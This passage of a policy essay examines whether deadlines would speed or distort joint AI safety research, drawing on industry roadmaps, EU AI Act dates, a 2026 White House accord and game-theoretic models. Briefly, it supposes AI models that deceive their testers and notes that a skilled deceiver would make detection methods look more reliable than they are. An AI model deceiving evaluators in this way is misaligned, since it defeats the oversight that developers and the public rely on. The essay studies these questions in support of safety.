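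Anthropic assessed its models against the constitution and reported the results. It tried its tests on models it had deliberately made misaligned, though less thoroughly than it had planned. It began a regular review of training data, but stopped after finding that the review caught nothing its other checks had missed. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful. Since then, the roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment research, only the 90-day promise about the constitution.

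Anthropic chose both the goals and the dates, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well deadlines work in general. It was highly confident that it would complete the first project selection and the internal report, and it finished both on or about the due date.

The company that relies most openly on dates also decided in May not to set another dated goal on data retention. It had a major project under way, but thought other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough.

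### Safety frameworks for the Paris summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a framework explaining how they would judge and limit severe risks from their models. The frameworks were all due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies could write them separately, and the only penalty for missing the deadline was embarrassment.

Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the summit, and several others had published nothing by then. The FDA's decisions also cluster just before their target dates. But it's easier to finish a document on time than to make a discovery on time, partly because the author can decide how much to put in the document.

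Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, which allowed it to claim to have met the shared deadline. It said that a revised version would follow within three months, but it missed that deadline in May and published the finished framework only in August. Nobody penalised it for the delay.

### When the date is in a law

European Union legislators have set dates that companies can't change on their own. The EU's AI Act required a code of practice for general-purpose AI models by 2 May 2025. The code explains how developers can meet the Act's rules on transparency, copyright and safety. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late.

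Nobody was fined for the delay. But the legal duties were to begin on 2 August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was still not ready. The code appeared in time, and the duties began on schedule. The date with a fallback was met after the earlier date for the code was missed, but one case can't show that the fallback was the reason.

The technical standards for high-risk AI have taken much longer. These standards would tell companies in detail how to comply when they sell AI for purposes such as hiring or credit decisions. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by 30 April 2025. The two bodies missed that date, and companies faced legal duties from August 2026 without the standards.

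In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin some months after the standards were ready, and no later than a fixed date. This would have worked somewhat like a stopping rule, because slow work on the standards would have delayed the duties. Companies that sell AI take part in writing such standards, so some of those who would benefit from a delay could have helped cause it.

In 2026, legislators settled on fixed dates. Most duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the start date is now 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

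The postponement spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but it also rewards those that put off preparing. It concerns compliance by many kinds of company and has little to do with how hard AI developers search for new safety methods.

### New dates since September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

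The specific dates came later. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on several for the following weeks, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. These are the main dates that remained ahead in early December:

| Date | Who is to act | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Anthropic | Proposal on how governments can help outside evaluators work inside AI companies |
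| 31 December 2026 | The accord's signatories | An internal team, an external auditor and an announced process for controlling models |
| 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | Automated investigation of attacks, and central records of its AI development that AI can search for problems |
| 15 January 2027 | Anthropic | Policy options on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why it will publish none |
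| 31 January 2027 | The accord's signatories | Minimum standards for internal controls, and a first compliance review by a board committee |
| 1 July 2027 | Anthropic | A strong majority of a list of security improvements |

According to the White House, the signatories "committed" to having minimum standards by the end of January, but will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. They have four weeks to hire an auditor, which is enough time to sign a contract but hardly enough to complete a serious audit. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

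All of the accord's dates concern oversight. An auditor may discover that a company's controls are weak, but hiring one does not require anyone to find a better way to control a model.

The companies' promise in the accord to meet regularly to set safety standards has no date, but it may matter more for joint research. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the meetings might let them cooperate with less fear of competition law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down together and argued that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver first. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. If courts accept that claim, developers may hesitate to agree on any shared date that holds back a product, even for safety.

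Anthropic's two policy goals came out of the same debate. The company set them in October, after promising to give outside evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information. It can meet the January goal with either a proposal or an explanation of why it has none, so the deadline doesn't guarantee a policy.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that it would resemble the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, though that timing is not binding, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources.

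The US government has also set itself a deadline. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

Other recent promises have no clear timetable. In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

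In contrast to the White House accord, the Australian government announced plans on 10 November for mandatory security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports for developers of the most advanced models, with a new regulator and significant penalties. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet said when any of this would begin.

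## Would a deadline speed or distort joint safety research among AI developers?

Suppose two AI developers jointly search for a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, and agree that both may use whatever either finds. No date that developers or governments have set so far would end such a search, and nobody appears to have proposed one that would. Published work covers related questions, such as whether developers do too little safety research. Any claim here about a deadline is an inference from the models of the two laboratories, and some of those models' assumptions fit AI developers better than others.

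### Do the models fit?

Several authors treat the benefit of safety research as shared. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) pointed out that developers could free-ride on training data that others collect to make models safer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls safety research a public good and describes a coordination problem among the developers who would have to supply it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because they pay for it upfront while rivals pick up much of the benefit. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and favours compulsory insurance as a remedy.)

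But AI developers, unlike the two laboratories, are also rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the companies race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule.

Rivalry makes safety work more expensive, because people and chips that a developer puts into safety are not improving its product. It can also end free-riding. In the first example, a breakthrough was worth 1 to each partner, a unit of work cost 0.25 and the starting belief was 0.8. Suppose the finder still gets 1 but the other partner gets only s, because the finder also wins customers or prestige. The earlier algebra then gives each partner's effort without a deadline as

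u = r(1 − c/p) / ((n − 1)(c − 1 + s)).

When s is 1, this is the old formula, and each partner starts at 0.275 of its maximum rate. Each starts at 0.46 of that rate when s is 0.9 and at full effort when s is 0.8, so in the last case a deadline can do little to speed up the work.

So a fairly small private advantage is enough to get the partners working, but it is unclear whether AI developers have one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found that competition generally leads companies that build on somebody else's language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model's provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. The leading developers provide such models, so their private advantage may be small.

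The assumption that partners cannot see each other's effort fits AI developers well for now. Developers can read each other's papers but cannot see how many people or chips a rival puts into safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that a regulator would have to observe how companies classify their computing to enforce a minimum share for safety research. Auditors and outside evaluators may make some of this effort visible, though theory and Brütt's experiment give conflicting answers about whether partners would then work less or more.

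Some projects are less certain to be feasible than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says it is difficult to predict which research will succeed. According to Trout, companies have long refined established methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, but building systems that are safe by design would take scientific breakthroughs. Refining a method resembles Georgiadis's project with a known amount of work, where the right deadline recovered nearly all the loss from free-riding. Searching for a breakthrough is more like the blood test, where the deadline helped the partners very little.

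Of the conditions for a useful deadline, recognisable success is the one joint safety research meets least well. Doctors can try a blood test on patients whose diagnosis they know, but a method for catching deception may work on every current model and fail on the next one. A model that deceives well would also make the method look better than it is. Two developers could therefore honestly disagree about whether they had succeeded.

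The models also assume that a failed attempt does no harm beyond wasted effort, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* warns that some safety research might be harmful. For instance, an experiment might require training a more dangerous model. A deadline can reduce this danger by reducing the number of trials. In the first example, the partners do 1.23 units of work on average without a deadline and 0.98 with the ten-month deadline. With a fifth fewer trials, the total danger falls unless haste makes each trial at least a quarter more dangerous.

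A credible deadline is hard to set, because nobody who worries about AI would want to forbid safety research after a certain date, and a large developer can fund more of it alone. A deadline can end only the joint programme, meaning the pooled money and staff or the agreement to share results. Ending the sharing agreement would remove the temptation to wait for a partner's later success, but one developer might then have a safeguard that the other lacks.

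### The case for speed

Safety findings are most valuable before more capable systems arrive. Suppose such systems will arrive at an unpredictable moment, after two years on average, and that a method found later is worthless. This risk affects the partners like an extra discount rate of 50 percent a year. If they bear the whole loss from a late finding themselves, both start at full effort even without a deadline.

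Urgency therefore justifies a deadline only if delay hurts the public more than it hurts the developers. If the partners ignore the arrival and search as slowly as before, the public's expected payoff is 0.37 without a deadline and 0.54 with the ten-month one, again counting a breakthrough as 1.

One reason to expect such a gap is that, in Gan's racing model, each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates and ignores losses to people outside the industry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 document that grew out of a meeting of AI scientists, is more hopeful about the developers. It notes that competing companies and nations also have incentives to find common interests.

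More safety research may still be a weak substitute for slower development. In Gan's scenario, three racing companies spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three raise that share to 25 percent, the risk falls to 54 percent, while a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4 percent. These figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a deadline which only gets developers to do more safety work would leave most of the risk in place.

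### What a date could distort

A deadline makes partners abandon some projects that would have worked, which is a serious loss when the project is a safeguard that many people would depend on.

One remedy is to set a deadline for each approach instead of one for the whole problem. Suppose the partners drop the first approach on a fixed date and then have ten months to pursue a second, equally promising one. Having a second approach to fall back on weakens their effort on the first, so to keep them at full effort, the first deadline has to fall at about four and a half months. The two stages together last at most fourteen and a half months and have an 80 percent chance of success, compared with 65 percent for a single approach.

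Separate long-term funding, another possible remedy, can undo the deadline's effect. Suppose a charity promises that an outside team will continue the same search for ten months after the deadline, at the pace of one laboratory, and give the partners whatever it finds. The partners would then wait for that team as they once waited for each other, and the full-effort deadline would shrink from ten months to about four. Long-term funding does less damage if it supports work on a different problem.

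Near a deadline, partners may also keep quiet about what they have found. In the second example, where a first marker is worth 10 and a second 3, a first success stays hidden for most of the fifteen months on average. An AI developer may find it even easier to stay silent, because it can use a safeguard in its own products without telling anyone. If private use halved what a successful partner loses by waiting, that partner would be willing to stay silent for up to seven years instead of three and a half, and the other developer's customers would go without the safeguard during that time.

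Claims of success become less trustworthy as the deadline approaches. Suppose that after ten months every team that has failed claims success anyway. Without checks, only 65 percent of the claims are true. If independent testers catch 70 percent of the false claims, 86 percent of the remaining claims are true, and if they catch 90 percent, 95 percent are. It is hard to build a test that good for a property as elusive as honesty.

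Trout describes how American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect plants and write report cards after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute's findings now affect what each operator pays for insurance, which gives its inspectors influence. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum is very far from being able to play a similar role for AI.

A deadline may do the most harm to developers' choice of project. Like a scientist with a short grant, developers with a short joint programme have reason to prefer a modest project to an ambitious one. If Trout is right that companies neglect exploratory research, a deadline would push them further towards the refinements they already make.

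A subsidy can reduce free-riding without this side effect. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that governments match developers' contributions to safety projects under a formula called quadratic finance, which favors projects with many backers. If each of n developers gives 1, the project receives a total of n². If one of them then gives slightly more, the project receives about n times the extra amount, so a developer that considers only its own benefit has about as much reason to give as one that considers everyone's. However, the scheme subsidizes contributions of money and does nothing about researchers who work slowly once they are funded.

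Developers could also agree to give extra credit to the partner who makes the discovery, as in Wu's contract. But the same contract suits all partners only if their research is equally productive, which is unlikely for AI developers of very different sizes and strengths.

### A funder's date and a regulator's date

A funder's money ends at its deadline, which matters to a university group that depends on grants but little to a developer whose own budget is many times larger than the Frontier Model Forum's fund. A funder can therefore hurry the outside researchers who do most of the jointly funded work, but not the developers who pay for it.

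A regulator can attach a legal penalty to missing the deadline. Suppose that in the second example each partner must pay 2 if neither has found anything by the date. A first success is then worth 12 to each partner instead of 10, because it also avoids the penalty. A partner is willing to keep working until the chance that the other has nothing falls to 2/9, compared with 2/7 before, and the best deadline rises from 1.25 to 1.50 years. The chance that both end up with nothing falls from 8 to 5 percent. Each partner's expected gain, net of any penalty, rises slightly from 6.39 to 6.43.

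This improvement comes entirely from the extra three months. If the regulator adds the penalty but leaves the date at fifteen months, the partners work as hard as before, because they were already at full effort, and each loses an average of 0.16 in penalties. The penalty can therefore produce more research only if the regulator also allows more time.

Regulators usually fine companies one at a time, which changes the incentives again. Suppose each developer without a success of its own is fined slightly more than 2, whatever its partner has found. Even a second success is then worth its cost of 5, because it adds 3 and avoids the fine. Both developers therefore work at full effort whatever the deadline. Neither has a reason to hide a success, because the news would not slow its partner down. But both may do work that one could have done for the two of them, and somebody must establish who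 found what.

A penalty for failure gives developers a reason to claim success falsely. If the penalty is 2 and testers catch a false claim with probability q, a developer that has failed will admit it only if the additional fine for a false claim is at least 2/q − 2, which is about 0.9 if testers catch 70 percent of false claims and 8 if they catch 20 percent.

A deadline set by law is harder to correct than one set by a funder. A funder can set different deadlines for different projects and learn from the results, while a law tends to set one deadline for everybody before anyone knows how difficult the research is.

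Developers might prefer to agree on a date among themselves, but competition law could prevent this if the date delays a product. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action may deter developers from working together on safety. A date that only ends a research programme should be easier to agree on because it doesn't restrict any product.

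### What if nobody has found anything by the date?

The effect of a deadline depends on whether developers may release their systems without a safeguard once it passes. The second example can describe a product that is worth 10 to each developer with one safeguard and 13 with two. If the law forbids release without a safeguard, the product is worth nothing until somebody finds one. If the law allows it, the product already has some value to each developer, so finding the first safeguard adds less.

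| If there is no safeguard at the date | What a first success adds | Best deadline for the partners | Chance that they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release allowed, worth 6 to each | 4 | None, because nobody searches | 100% |
| Release allowed, worth 3 to each | 7 | 8 months | 25% |
| Release forbidden | 10 | 15 months | 8% |
| Release forbidden, and each pays 2 | 12 | 18 months | 5% |

In the first row, a success adds less than the 5 it costs, so no deadline can make the partners look for one. This row may be the most realistic for a product that sells well without the safeguard.

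Voluntary rules leave developers free to go ahead. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concluded that the public could not rely on that version of OpenAI's safety policy to prevent harm, and found that the policy called for attention to competition in a way that made the company more willing to release dangerous capabilities.

A ban on release can make developers work even without an end date. If the ban lasts until somebody develops the required safeguard, every month of it costs them revenue. It works like the shrinking reward in the second example, which needed no deadline either. But developers have to believe the ban will hold, and the safeguard may turn out to be impossible, in which case they would press for an exception while rivals in other countries caught up.

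Gan's paper on risk ceilings describes a scenario in which a regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and keep AI development to 30 months at most. Without more safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. At the assumed productivity of safety research, closing that gap would take at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety.

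If safety research is only half as productive as that, closing the gap takes at least 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep its promises on both the date and the danger limit. If it keeps the date, the final model is at least one and a half times as dangerous as the limit allows. If it keeps the limit, development finishes late, and nobody can say in advance by how much. Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator has to decide which promise it would break before it knows whether it must break one.

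*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes something close to the opposite of a research deadline. It argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to allow enough time to solve the critical safety problems, and it leaves most decisions about what to do during the moratorium for later. The disagreement over deadlines is mainly about how hard the problems are. A deadline can get developers to do the necessary work if a method is likely to turn up within a year or two of serious effort, but it will only make the project fail early if the problems need decades.

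### Should a law make developers share safety findings at once?

A duty to disclose would stop partners from staying silent before a deadline, but it would also bring back the free-riding that secrecy reduces. Campbell and colleagues found that such a duty leaves partners worse off when they can choose the best deadline. They did not study how it affects people outside the partnership, who may be using unsafe systems while a safeguard is kept secret. The second example gives some idea of that effect.

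| Rule | Safeguard available after seven months | After fifteen months | Net value to each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, fifteen-month deadline | 0% | 92% | 6.39 |
| Duty, fifteen-month deadline | 13% | 74% | 5.00 |
| Duty, seven-month deadline | 69% | 69% | 5.00 |

If the date stays at fifteen months, the duty gives outsiders some early protection but lowers their chance of having any in the end. Suppose they value each month of protection equally until new technology makes the safeguard useless. They gain from the duty only if the safeguard becomes useless within about three years and two months of the start of the search.

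A regulator that imposes the duty should also bring the date forward. With a seven-month deadline, the partners work at full effort from the start and publish at once. They lose nothing compared with the later date, and outsiders do better than under secrecy as long as the safeguard would become useless within about four years and five months. AI systems change fast enough that many safeguards may not last that long. (If a second safeguard is worth 30 percent as much to outsiders as the first, the limit falls to just over three years, because secrecy produces more second successes.)

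The duty would be hard to enforce because a developer cannot prove that it has found nothing. A regulator that puts the public first would have the same trouble getting confidential reports as Campbell and colleagues' benevolent moderator.

These objections apply to sharing solutions. Sharing dangers is different, because a developer that learns of a new way that models fail has more reason to work on safety. Felstead includes incidents and near misses among the things developers could share, so that others learn from them sooner and do not repeat the same mistakes. A law could require developers to report dangers immediately but give them more time to report solutions.

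Gan shows that if every company published its findings on AI capability immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. But Gan also notes that companies publish late or in part, and that published findings reach foreign rivals. The argument does not apply to safety findings, because publishing them does not change the race for capability. Some research advances both safety and capability, and a disclosure law would have to specify how to treat it.

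### When would a date probably help, and when would it harm?

A deadline would probably help developers who have a real joint project, with a well-defined result that outsiders can test and a good chance of reaching it within a year or two. A shared set of tests for dangerous capabilities would likely qualify. The partners should have little to gain individually from finishing first, since otherwise they would hurry anyway. They should also lose something if they have nothing to show by the deadline, and have no free substitute to wait for. The date should err on the late side, unless the law also requires immediate disclosure.

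A deadline would probably harm a search for entirely new ways to make AI safe, where nobody knows how long the work will take or how to recognise success. It encourages developers to choose something easier or to claim more than they have found. The harm would be greatest if developers were allowed to release a system once the deadline passed, whether or not they had found a safeguard.

A deadline could help developers finish the kinds of joint work they already do. But the harder research would require them to start a joint search, and a deadline gives them no reason to do that.
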